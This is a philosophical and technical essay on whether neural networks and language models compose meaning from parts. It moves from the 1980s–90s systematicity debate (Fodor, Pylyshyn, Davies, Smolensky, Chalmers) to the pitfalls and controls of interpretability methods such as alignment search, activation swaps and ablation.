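In two of the three models Wessel tested, the activity copied from one run to another encoded information about the particular words as well as the rule, so the swaps only partly worked. Philosophers anticipated this kind of problem in the late 1980s. They argued that a network with distributed representations lacks the cleanly separable internal parts that composition seems to need, although they disagreed about what it has instead.

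### The phrase book argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), start from the observation that understanding is systematic, meaning that people who can understand some sentences can also understand certain others. Nobody who speaks English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised an enormous phrase book could easily have such gaps. She might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

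They explained this by proposing that people build the thoughts that John loves the girl and that the girl loves John from the same mental parts. They expected animals to do something similar, since it would be odd if an animal could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the reverse. They argued that networks have no such parts. If one unit stands for each of John, loving and the girl, the same three units are active for both sentences, so the active units don't show who loves whom. They held that replacing each unit with a pattern over many units changes nothing relevant. A network could still run a traditional symbol-processing system, as a computer chip does, but then the symbols would explain the systematicity.

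Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replies that this argument would also rule out composition in networks that run a symbol-processing system, yet everyone, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, agrees that such networks are possible and can compose. Some step must therefore be wrong, and Chalmers thinks it is the one from single units to patterns. A single unit for John can only be on or off, but a pattern for John can vary with the words around it and his place in the sentence, so the pattern for John as lover can differ from the pattern for John as loved. Chalmers admits that this variation only makes composition possible, and that the standard networks of the time did not use it.

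### Davies's argument

Davies saw the same variation as an obstacle. His argument of 1989 and 1990 runs as follows:

1. A system tacitly knows the axiom for "F" only if one mechanism helps to process every sentence containing "F".
2. One mechanism can respond to all those sentences only if they share a physical property that engages it.
3. In a network with distributed representations, the pattern for "F" changes with its context, so the sentences share no such property.
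4. Such a network therefore has no mechanism that strictly corresponds to the axiom.

The third premise comes from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, whose standard example was coffee. In Budding's version of the example, "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" contain the same word, but a network is likely to represent it with a somewhat different pattern in each phrase, and no single pattern is present every time the word appears.

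Davies concluded that the structured theory is at best approximately true of such a network. He also seems right to deny that the network simply embodies the list theory. That theory requires a hundred separate causes, but "Fa" and "Fb" may produce overlapping patterns that pass through many of the same connections.

The third premise is false of the first step in a transformer. The word "coffee" has the same embedding in every sentence, apart from any information about its position, and the other words affect it only in later layers. But this meets Davies's requirement only trivially, because the imaginary list network described earlier also had an input unit for "F". His argument has to be about the later layers, where the pattern for a word changes with the words around it.

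### When the context makes a difference

Whether the shift matters depends on what the next layer does with it. Suppose three units in a middle layer represent the predicate. The pattern for "F" is a fixed part, (2, 1, 0), plus a remainder that depends on the name: (1, −1, 0) with "a", (0, 1, −1) with "b" and (−1, 0, 1) with "c". The patterns for "G" have a different fixed part and the same remainders.

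| Sentence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fa | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fb | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Fc | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ga | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gb | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Gc | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

No unit has the same value in any two of the "F" sentences. But a unit in the next layer that adds the three units' values receives 3 whenever the predicate is "F" and 0 whenever it is "G". The remainders always cancel, so they have no effect on this unit. The sum is also a syntactic property in Davies's sense, because it is a physical feature of the pattern that determines what happens next. Variation with context therefore doesn't establish his third premise.

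Now suppose that the next layer adds only units 1 and 2. The sums are 3, 4 and 2 for the "F" sentences and 0, 1 and −1 for the "G" sentences. If the layer responds to anything above 1.5, it responds to every "F" sentence and no "G" sentence, and the remainder affects only the strength of the signal. If it responds only above 2.5, it misses "Fc". Davies's phrase "approximately true" fits the network with the higher threshold well. It fits the other network less well, because ordinary computers also use thresholds to remove small variations in the voltages that stand for a 1.

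The next layer could also treat the same six patterns as a list. One unit responds when unit 1 is above 2.5, which happens only for "Fa". Another responds when unit 2 is above 1.5, which happens only for "Fb", and a third responds when units 2 and 3 add up to more than 1.5, which happens only for "Fc". A probe would still easily find the sum of 3, but nothing in the network responds to it.

A researcher could distinguish the list from the adding unit by taking the whole pattern for "F" from "Fb" and inserting it while the network processes "Fa". The adding unit still receives 3, so the sentence still means that John is bald. In the list network, the unit for "Fb" comes on instead, and the answer becomes that Harry is bald. Distributed alignment search looks for directions like the one along which the sum changes. After finding one, the researcher also has to vary everything else in the pattern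 and check whether the answer stays the same.

A remainder can be irrelevant for one purpose and useful for another. In the table, it identifies the name, which the network might need elsewhere to output who is bald. In ordinary language, it may contribute to the word's meaning. For example, "coffee" refers to a liquid when people drink it and a seed when they plant it, and a network that did not represent this difference would capture less of the meaning. For such words, a good structured theory would need to specify how context changes the word's contribution, and the test would be whether the network makes that change uniformly.

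### Is it enough to be close?

Budding replies to Davies by weakening his second premise. In her view, the "F" sentences need not share an identical property as long as the network puts inputs with similar meanings close together in its vector space, which leads it to process them similarly. She cites the fact-editing experiments as indirect evidence, since one edit often carried over to paraphrases whose input patterns were not identical.

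This has some merit. Some networks use units that pass on positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If two patterns in such a network are close enough, they turn on the same units at every layer and so pass through the same chain of weights. But how close they need to be depends on the weights, and distance alone can be a poor guide. In the table, the pattern for "Fa" is 2.24 from that for "Ga" and 2.45 from those for "Fb" and "Fc". Every "F" pattern is closer to the "G" pattern with the same name than to any other "F" pattern, although the adding unit sorts all six correctly.

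Closeness can also group words that a speaker has to distinguish. Budding traces this to the distributional hypothesis that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Hot" and "cold" occur in very similar contexts. A network that processed them alike would get much right about how they apply to soup and weather, but would miss the most important difference between them.

In *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation*, Chalmers made a related proposal about networks in general. He thinks a network that has learned about cats, mice and elephants will probably place a hamster near the mice in its representational space and so treat it appropriately. But he cautions that the arrangement of the space isn't enough, because the network also needs processes that use it, and Budding's condition needs the same caution.

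The computer scientist Steven Phillips was more sceptical. In *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?*, he objected that some experimenters gave their networks similar codes for all nouns or all verbs at the start, and so supplied something the networks were supposed to learn. Modern language models avoid this problem because they learn their embeddings in training. But his example of the word "dogs", which is a noun in "John loves dogs" and a verb in "John dogs Mary", still applies to them. The written word is identical in both, so a network has to use the surrounding sentence, not similarity between words, to tell which role it plays. A follow-up paper, *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, argued that similarity between the parts cannot account for systematicity in general.

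Budding's condition is best read as a rough sign of where to look for a shared mechanism. Based on the table, a more exact condition seems to be that the inputs must agree in whatever the next stage responds to, even if they are far apart in other respects.

### Networks and look-up tables

In 1998 the philosopher Jürgen Schröder raised a different objection to Davies, arguing that his criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. Neither has a separate mechanism for each word, so neither is causally systematic. This is a problem because a network may handle new sentences, for which a table has no entry. Davies did not think that distributed networks embody the list theory, but because both systems fail his criterion, it can't be used to explain how they differ.

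Schröder also thought that Davies's notion of a syntactic property was too weak to support Davies's conclusion that causally systematic thought requires a language of thought, meaning sentence-like symbols in the mind. The constant sum in the table, for example, meets Davies's definition, but a total of 3 spread over three units is not much like a word.

To distinguish networks from look-up tables, Schröder proposed a modified account of causal systematicity and connected it with the idea that one physical basis can support several dispositions. In copper, for example, the same mobile electrons explain the disposition to conduct heat and the disposition to conduct electricity. On this view, Evans's speaker could have twenty dispositions, one for each word, even if a single network of connections underlies them all, whereas Evans had wanted twenty distinct states.

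This relaxed requirement is too easy to meet. In many networks, nearly every weight has some influence on every output. If a common cause only has to help produce all the answers of a certain kind, then the whole network is a common cause of its answers about baldness and about everything else. Every such network would meet the requirement, including one that had memorised each sentence separately.

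A network with two weights can store unrelated facts in a distributed way. Suppose the network multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results, and it has to map (1, 1) to 5 and (1, −1) to 1. Weights of 3 and 2 work, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 − 2 = 1. Both weights contribute to both answers, and removing either one makes both answers wrong.

If the first fact changes so that (1, 1) goes with 7, the new weights are 4 and 3, since 4 + 3 = 7 and 4 − 3 = 1. Every weight in the network has changed, but the second fact has not. The network is therefore a look-up table with two entries, even though neither entry has a weight of its own. A larger network can store a hundred arbitrary sentence meanings in the same way if the hundred input patterns are all at right angles to each other. Ablating single weights in that network would suggest that everything is shared, but revising one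 meaning at a time would show that each can change without affecting the others, as in a list.

The example also shows that several dispositions can share one basis without the network composing, since the same two weights support both dispositions, one for each fact. A composing network differs from a table in having dispositions that correspond to words rather than to whole sentences.

Budding says that a causal common factor should take part in all the transitions of a given kind and in no others. This condition would exclude the whole network as the cause behind "F", because the whole network also takes part in the answers about happiness. But if "parts" means units or weights, the condition excludes too much. Budding warns that distributed units help to code many things at once, so the mechanism for "F" would usually fail the condition too. The condition is more plausible for directions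 in activity space. In the table of six patterns, units 1 and 2 each vary with both the predicate and the name, but their sum depends only on the predicate.

A more practical test is to count changes. In the earlier example, making "a" denote Paul took one change in the structured network and ten in the list network. In a distributed network, the one change may involve many weights, but the researcher should be able to specify it without considering the ten sentences separately. Retraining a list network until all ten came out as she wanted would not pass the test, because she would be going through the sentences herself. The change also has to act before any look-up, since a swap made afterwards can succeed even in a list network.

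Under this test, a distributed network can differ from a look-up table even if it has no separate part for each word, and a network whose parts are all connected to each other can still be a look-up table. This answers both Schröder's objection and the problem of the whole network, but it makes the result a matter of degree. If one change gets eight of the ten sentences right and the other two need their own corrections, the structured theory is approximately true of the network, and the researcher can report how close the approximation is.

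### Parts that disappear into a sum

The best-known proposal for putting structured sentences into distributed form comes from Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. In this scheme, each unit multiplies a feature of a role by a feature of whatever fills it, and the network adds up the results for all the roles.

Take "John loves the girl" and leave the verb aside. Let John be (1, 2) and the girl (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). Multiplying each of John's numbers by each of the lover's gives four units:

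| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The girl as loved one | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| John loves the girl (sum) | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| The girl loves John (sum) | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The two sentences have different patterns, so the network avoids the confusion that Fodor and Pylyshyn found in networks with one unit per word. It can also recover the parts. Half the sum of units 1 and 2 is 1, and half the sum of units 3 and 4 is 2. This gives (1, 2), the pattern for John, so John is the lover. Using half the differences instead gives (3, 1), the pattern for the girl, so she is the loved one. These steps depend only on the roles, so they work for any two people.

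Fodor and Pylyshyn had objected to an earlier kind of code, in which "John-agent" and "John-patient" were unrelated features, because it doesn't explain why a system that has one feature should have the other. In Smolensky's scheme, the patterns for John as lover and John as loved one are both built from the same pair of numbers representing John, so a system that has John and the two roles can produce either pattern.

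The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin (1991) put a dilemma to Smolensky in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are no basis for a theory of the mind. If they explain it through processes that are sensitive to the parts of a representation, they merely implement the symbol-processing theory. Fodor and McLaughlin also doubted that the parts in Smolensky's scheme could cause anything. When the network represents that John loves the girl, its units hold 4, −2, 3 and 1. The pattern for John as lover (1, 1, 2 and 2) is one of the patterns summed to produce those values, but it is not itself active anywhere. Fodor and McLaughlin called such parts imaginary.

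There are infinitely many ways to split 4, −2, 3 and 1 into two patterns, so the four numbers alone don't determine which patterns represent John and the girl. The way the rest of the network responds to them can. If a later unit receives half the sum of units 1 and 2, it receives John's first feature, and that quantity affects what the unit does. Similarly, when someone pushes a box north-east, it moves north as well as east without a separate push north. Part of a sum can have effects as long as something responds to it, and an intervention can test whether anything does.

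The dispute continued for years. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, used Smolensky's scheme to argue that networks can explain systematicity without implementing a symbol-processing system, while Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, maintained that Smolensky's solution still didn't work. Much of the disagreement is about which theory of the mind explains systematicity. A network that implemented a symbol-processing system would still generalise compositionally, so either side of Fodor and McLaughlin's second option would give a positive answer to the question of whether a given network does so.

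### Containing a part and being able to recover it

van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, gives a name to what Smolensky's patterns have. A representation is concatenative if it literally contains its parts, as "P & Q" contains a "P". It is functionally compositional if there are general and reliable ways to build it from its parts and to get them back, whether or not it contains them.

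Van Gelder's example uses the code numbers that the logician Kurt Gödel assigned to formulas. If the sign for "not" has the number 3 and the sentence letter P has the number 5, then "not P" has the number 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. We can recover the 3 and the 5 by counting how many times 1944 divides by 2 and by 3, but neither digit appears in "1944".

These code numbers meet Davies's condition of syntactic structure, unlike the random code numbers for Evans's sentences. In this coding, every formula that begins with "not" has a number divisible by 8 but not by 16. A simple device could detect that property and treat all those formulas alike without storing a list of them. So a representation can have a property that a shared mechanism can respond to without containing a symbol for a word.

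Functional compositionality is still too weak to show that a system composes. A clerk could use a table that lists a translation for 1944 and for every other number he meets. He would never need to take a number apart, even though the numbers would be as easy to take apart as before. Similarly, successfully decoding a language model's activity doesn't show that the model composes.

### Operating on the whole pattern

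Fodor and McLaughlin held that a process can respond to the structure of a representation only if the parts are explicitly present in it. Chalmers wanted to show that a network can respond to structure without extracting the parts. One could instead reply that a network can always extract them first, as in the example of John and the girl, but it would then do what a symbol-processing system does, with an extra step.

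He used sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passive forms, such as "Michael is loved by John". There were five names and five verbs, which made 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. The experiment had two stages:

1. One network learned to compress each of the 250 sentences into a pattern over 13 units and to expand the pattern into the sentence again. This design, called recursive auto-associative memory, came from Jordan Pollack.
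2. Another network learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for the matching passive sentence. Chalmers trained it on 75 of the 125 pairs.

Chalmers then gave the second network the 50 active sentences it had not been trained on. All 50 resulting patterns expanded into the correct passive sentence, and a version that went from passive to active was also right every time. He points out that if he had trained the network on all 125 pairs, it might have been working as a look-up table. A table with 75 entries would have done no better than chance on the other 50.

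Smolensky's scheme shows how an operation of this type can work. To turn "John loves the girl" into "the girl loves John", a network only has to reverse the signs of units 2 and 4, so that 4, −2, 3, 1 becomes 4, 2, 3, −1. The same reversal works for any two people, so a single mechanism applies to every sentence of this form, as Davies asked. The network never makes the parts explicit by producing a separate pattern for either person.

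It is less certain whether Chalmers's own network did something comparable. It had a layer of 13 hidden units between its input and output, and he didn't examine what they did. They might have held something close to the separate names, in which case the network would have extracted the parts. Swapping activity in that layer between sentences could have shown whether it did.

The untrained sentences were also less new than the word "untrained" suggests. The first network had been trained to compress and expand all 250 sentences, including the 50 test pairs, so only the step from active to passive was new. Phillips adds that the words of each class shared a feature in their codes. He also reports Robert Hadley's finding that every word had, in all likelihood, already appeared in training in every position it could occupy. If 75 sentences are chosen at random from 125, the chance that a particular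 name never appears as the subject is about one in a trillion, which supports Hadley's finding.

Hadley distinguished weak systematicity, success with new combinations of words in familiar positions, from strong systematicity, success with a word in a position where it never appeared in training. Phillips tested for strong systematicity with the seemingly trivial task of reproducing a pair such as "John, Mary". In a simple feedforward network with separate output units for each position, if Mary is always first in training, the unit for "Mary in second place" learns only to stay off. What the network has learned about "Mary in first place" cannot help, because that knowledge is in different weights.

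A recurrent network, which takes in one word at a time and uses the same weights for each, did better. Phillips trained it on pairs drawn from five items, one of which never came second. When tested on that item in second place, the network averaged 76% over five attempts after 50 training pairs, and reproduced it perfectly after 200. Sharing weights between positions evidently helps, and transformers do this too. But Phillips concludes that the recurrent network is not systematic in general, because his criterion also requires a network to answer questions about a pair, such as which item came second.

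## When intervention results mislead

An intervention can lead a researcher to report a compositional mechanism that a network doesn't have (a false positive) or to overlook one that it does (a false negative). Distributed representations make both mistakes more likely. The researcher has to search for the right directions in the network's activity and may find directions that the network never uses. A test of single units or attention heads can miss a mechanism that is spread over many of them.

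### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations as alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what follows if researchers allow any reversible map. They proved that every algorithm for a task then counts as a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

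- One could list its possible inputs one by one, as one can with sentences.
- Different inputs produce different activity at every layer.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Evans's language shows how such a map can work. Suppose a network gets all hundred sentences right and has a different pattern of activity for each. A researcher arranges the sentences at random in ten rows and ten columns, so that "Fa" might share a row with "Hc". She then proposes that the network works out each sentence's row and column and looks up the meaning where they cross. An unrestricted map can translate each pattern into a row and column, and back again. When she swaps the row, the map gives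 the network its own pattern for the sentence at the new crossing, and the network answers as predicted. This nonsensical hypothesis scores 100%, even though the random grid exists only in the map.

Sutter and colleagues also tried this in practice, using small neural networks as maps. In one task, a language model had to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the giver was the person named first. They tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Only the two largest models had learned the task, but the maps reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes.

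An untrained model has no algorithm for the task, so the algorithm must have come from the map. A swap combines activity from two sentences in a way that no single sentence produces, and the map can translate that combination into any activity that happens to yield the right name.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed on the untrained model they tried but worked perfectly on the trained version. A rotation also worked reasonably well on the trained version.

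Testing on new names is not enough by itself, because a powerful map could learn to work out the answer from the words in the sentence and so succeed with new names too. Such a map should do about equally well on an untrained model, as long as that model's activity still distinguishes the words. The difference between the trained and untrained models' scores is therefore better evidence than either score alone.

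### Which maps should count?

Researchers can respond to the theorem by restricting the maps, but they need a reason to choose one restriction over another. Sutter and colleagues found that scores from rotations tracked a model's performance during training more closely than scores from complex maps did. They took this as a hint that the model encodes the variable linearly, but say they can't formalise the argument.

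The way networks are built gives a better reason to start with simple maps. Units in the next layer start by taking weighted sums, so they can read a direction in one step. Reading a more complicated arrangement takes further processing, and a complex map may do processing that the network itself never does. However, a network could still use a more complicated code over several layers.

In a 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues wrote that nobody knew of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. They also cited small recurrent networks that have such representations. A researcher who allows only rotations would miss these representations.

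*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that, even among linear maps, a stricter limit on which maps are allowed reduces false positives but may cause more false negatives. In harder tasks, rotations failed to recover meaningful representations. Adding a more general linear map, which can also stretch and skew the activity, made it possible to find spurious pathways. In one task, for example, the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

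### Directions that borrow a pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how swapping activations along a single direction can mislead. Its toy network copies a number from input to output through three hidden units. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2. Unit 1 doesn't affect the output, and unit 2 is always 0.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
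|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input is 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input is 1, with unit 3 from the second run | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input is 1, with the sum of units 1 and 2 from the second run | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last row is the false positive. The swap has to raise the sum of units 1 and 2 from 1 to 5, and because it moves along the direction of that sum, it splits the increase equally between them. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while unit 2 can affect the output but is the same for every input. Together they pass the test, although only unit 3 carries the number from input to output.

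Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on the task of identifying who receives something. They searched for a direction that records the order of the names, once in a feedforward layer and once in the residual stream. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference disappears on average, and above 100% it tends to shift to the other name.

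| Site | Direction found by the search | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the feedforward layer, most of the effect depended on activity that cannot influence the output in normal use. Swapping the whole layer slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect in the feedforward layer after replacing that layer's weights with random ones, so the search doesn't depend on anything the layer has learned. They suggest the same effect explains why fact editing can work where the model doesn't seem to store the fact.

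In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about distributed representations. They argue that genuine mechanisms also fail the check. In the toy network, removing the disconnected part of the direction for unit 3 leaves only 20% of its effect.

This result depends on whether one rescales the part of the direction that remains, which Wu and colleagues do not. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one does. If one rescales the remaining part to full length, as Makelov and colleagues did for GPT-2, both directions keep 100%. The check therefore can't separate the two in the toy network, but this doesn't mean it fails in GPT-2, where the two directions gave very different results.

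Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection about accuracy. The swap in the feedforward layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in preference still matters, because several components may contribute to the answer. This is reasonable, but a researcher who required high interchange intervention accuracy would not have concluded that this direction was a mechanism.

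Makelov and colleagues also reported misleading directions for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Wu and colleagues point out that each search used a single pair of facts and tested the direction on the same pair. A direction that only carries the answer would pass that test. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which tested the direction on new names, objects and sentence templates.

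### Activity that the network never produces

An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives the example of a small network that sorts inputs into two classes. Inputs in class A turn on one of two hidden units, inputs in class B turn on neither, and no input turns on a third. A researcher adds the average difference between the classes to an input from class B. For one such input, this turns on only the third unit, and the network outputs "A", as predicted, but through a pathway that it never uses without the intervention.

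The same study tested three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search on a language model. All three produced activity that differed from the models' natural activity. Such differences are often harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. But an intervention that seems harmless in one context can change the model's answer in another, and nobody can test every context.

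Large interventions deserve particular suspicion. According to the study, some of the experiments by Lindsey and colleagues multiplied features by up to 15, and Wessel multiplied a function vector by 25 to make Gemma follow a rule. These experiments show that the models can respond in the predicted way, but are weaker evidence of what the models normally do.

Unnatural activity also helps explain why the imaginary list network passed the subspace swap. The swap left its hidden units in a pattern that no sentence produces, but the output layer gives the same output for it as for the natural "Ga" pattern, so the difference is harmless by the study's definition. It would still be wrong to conclude that the network has no list, because showing that an intervention used no hidden pathway after the swap doesn't reveal how the network arrived at the swapped state.

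Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how well researchers can detect hidden pathways. They planted extra pathways in four language models with up to about 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on all the test sentences, so the models' answers didn't change. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them. The two tasks were choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that" and choosing a singular or plural verb.

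On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far an intervention moves activity from its natural range did worse than chance at detecting false successes. When one false and one genuine success were compared, the false one scored as more unnatural only 21–46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change in activity can be enough to change the answer through a planted pathway, while genuine successes often need a larger one.

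A test on later layers worked better. It limited each neuron there to its normal range when the model gives the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This measure ranked false successes above genuine ones 82–100% of the time when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to 39–70% in the three larger models.

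Distributed alignment search often relied on the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when these pathways were visible in individual neurons, 81–100% of the search's successes went mainly through them. The search succeeded about nine times out of ten in GPT-2 Small, so a high score would not have ruled out this mistake. It used the pathways much less on GPT-2's verbs, where the natural signal was stronger.

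The experiment shows that false successes can occur but doesn't measure how often they do. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. When Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the most obvious directions, however, about 30% of Qwen2.5-7B's successes on verbs seemed to depend on such neurons. The low figure for standard interventions is reassuring about that type of pathway, but the same check detected at most 2.6% of the false successes that used unusual combinations.

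### Mechanisms that ablation misses

Removing one head at a time can miss a mechanism that has backups, as in Tang and colleagues' circuit. If two heads can each supply the meaning of "F", the network fails on the sentences about baldness only when a researcher removes both.

Components can also change what they do after an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might encourage a network to develop backups. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) observed such self-repair across several model families and sizes after removing single attention heads. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, though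 it sometimes more than made up for the loss.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) examined how GPT-2 Small compensates for removed heads in the task of naming who receives something. Three "name mover" heads normally copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and two "negative" heads oppose it. After the researchers removed the name movers, the negative heads had less copying to counteract and opposed the right name less, which accounted for 39% of the compensation. Other heads, which had done little before, began to support the right name.

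Self-repair doesn't always require a backup component. Rushing and Nanda trace part of it to the model's final normalisation step, which rescales activity according to its overall size. If removing a head reduces that size, the step enlarges the remaining activity. An ablation therefore measures how well the network performs without a component, which may differ from what that component contributed.

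Restoring parts of a model can identify some that researchers would miss by removing parts one at a time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that if parts work in series, so that each is necessary, corrupting any one of them spoils the answer, and a researcher can find them all by corrupting each in turn. If they work in parallel, so that any one is enough, she should corrupt the whole input and restore the parts one at a time. Each part that brings back the right answer belongs to the mechanism.

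Swaps can also miss mechanisms. When Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in single attention heads of one GPT-2 layer, every head scored 0%. The two most important heads together scored less than 20%, but the layer's combined attention output scored about 48%. A researcher who tested only single heads would have concluded that the layer didn't carry the order of the names.

### Damage to unrelated outputs

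Evans's test checks whether removing a unit impairs performance only on sentences that contain a particular word. Where representations overlap, removing a unit rarely has such an isolated effect, so the test can miss a shared mechanism. In the earlier example, a later unit detected "F" by adding up the values of three units.

If a researcher switches off unit 1, the sums for "Fa", "Fb" and "Fc" fall from 3 to 0, 1 and 2. With a threshold of 1.5, the network now misses "F" in the first two sentences but still recognises it in the third. She might conclude that it has separate mechanisms for the three sentences, although the same sum identified "F" in all of them. If another part of the network uses unit 1 to identify who the sentence is about, switching it off will also affect sentences containing "G".

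Removing the whole direction that carries "F" is a better test, because it can leave other information in the same units intact. But the researcher has to find that direction first, and the search can produce false positives.

### Several explanations of one network

Even without these errors, the evidence may fit more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested this on networks that had learned simple functions of true-or-false inputs and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests for the same network, and one algorithm could match different subspaces.

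The same problem occurs in larger models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took small groups of neurons from three families of pretrained models and tested every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the example prompts with equivalent ones can substantially change which circuit a search finds.

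Some of this variety is harmless. If any one of three parallel heads is enough to produce an answer, seven combinations of heads work, and a search might return any of them. The researcher could still correctly conclude that the network has a redundant mechanism for "F". Differences between the circuits matter for Evans's question only if they change which sentences appear to share a cause.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in circuit analysis, within defensible limits, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. A claim of composition based on one circuit is therefore safer if the researcher repeats the search with other prompts and settings and finds the same shared component each time.

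Researchers also rely on assumptions they often leave unstated. *Position* (2026) lists several, including one in activation patching, that the components under study account for all the causal pathways. If another pathway exists, the researcher may describe one pathway correctly but wrongly conclude that the network always uses it.

### When do two networks have the same circuit?

Most detailed results come from small or older models, so it matters whether a circuit found in one model also exists in another. Attention heads in the same position in two models may have different functions, because training starts from random weights. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes comparing circuits by several criteria, including what their components do and when they appear during training. Its minimum standard is that the components have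 the same function. If two circuits meet that standard but develop at different times, the paper treats the difference as informative.

The minimum standard is too weak for Evans's question if "the same job" means only producing the same outputs, because the imaginary list and structured networks would both meet it. Models can match more closely than that and still differ. The circuits in Wessel's three models had the same three stages, but only Llama's induction heads seemed to carry the rule alone.

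*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a more formal method that simplifies each network into a causal model and compares the simplified versions, without matching individual heads or neurons. But a network can have more than one alignment map to its simplified version, so researchers still have to decide which maps to allow.

### Controls

Several controls can show whether a positive result says anything about the network:

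| Control | Mistake it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same search on an untrained network | The map supplies the algorithm | Unused pathways that training creates |
| The same test on a network that has memorised the task | The test cannot tell a table from a rule | Other rivals, such as partial regularities |
| New words and new pairs of inputs | The map has memorised its examples | A map that works out the answers itself |
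| Random subspaces of the same size | Any change of that size would have a similar effect | The advantage of choosing the best of many directions |
| A different kind of intervention | Errors peculiar to one method | Errors that both methods share |

The most direct comparison for testing the list theory is a network that has memorised the task. The network that learned addition modulo 113 would be convenient because it memorised its examples before it learned the general method. A researcher could run the same swaps on copies saved before and after that change.

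For Evans's language, she could assign the hundred meanings to the sentences at random and train a second network on the result. That network would have to memorise, because knowing what "Fa" and "Gb" mean would not help it work out what "Ga" means. The structured theory would no longer fit, so she would compare the network with a causal model that identifies the two words and looks up the meaning assigned to their sentence. If this network scored as well at some site as the original did, as it would at the word embeddings, a high score there could not be evidence of composition.

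Random subspaces are a fair comparison for a direction the researcher chose in advance, but they are too easy to beat if she found the direction by searching, because the search has already rejected thousands of worse ones. In that case, she should repeat the search under conditions where there is nothing to find, as Makelov and colleagues did with random weights.

Different methods can support each other, as they did for a direction in GPT-2's residual stream that was found by searching for one that changed the model's answers. A separate calculation identified the direction that would most shift the attention of the name mover heads from one name to the other. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, where 1 means identical and random directions would score about 0.03. The heads that earlier researchers had identified as the source of the information also wrote to the direction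 from the search.

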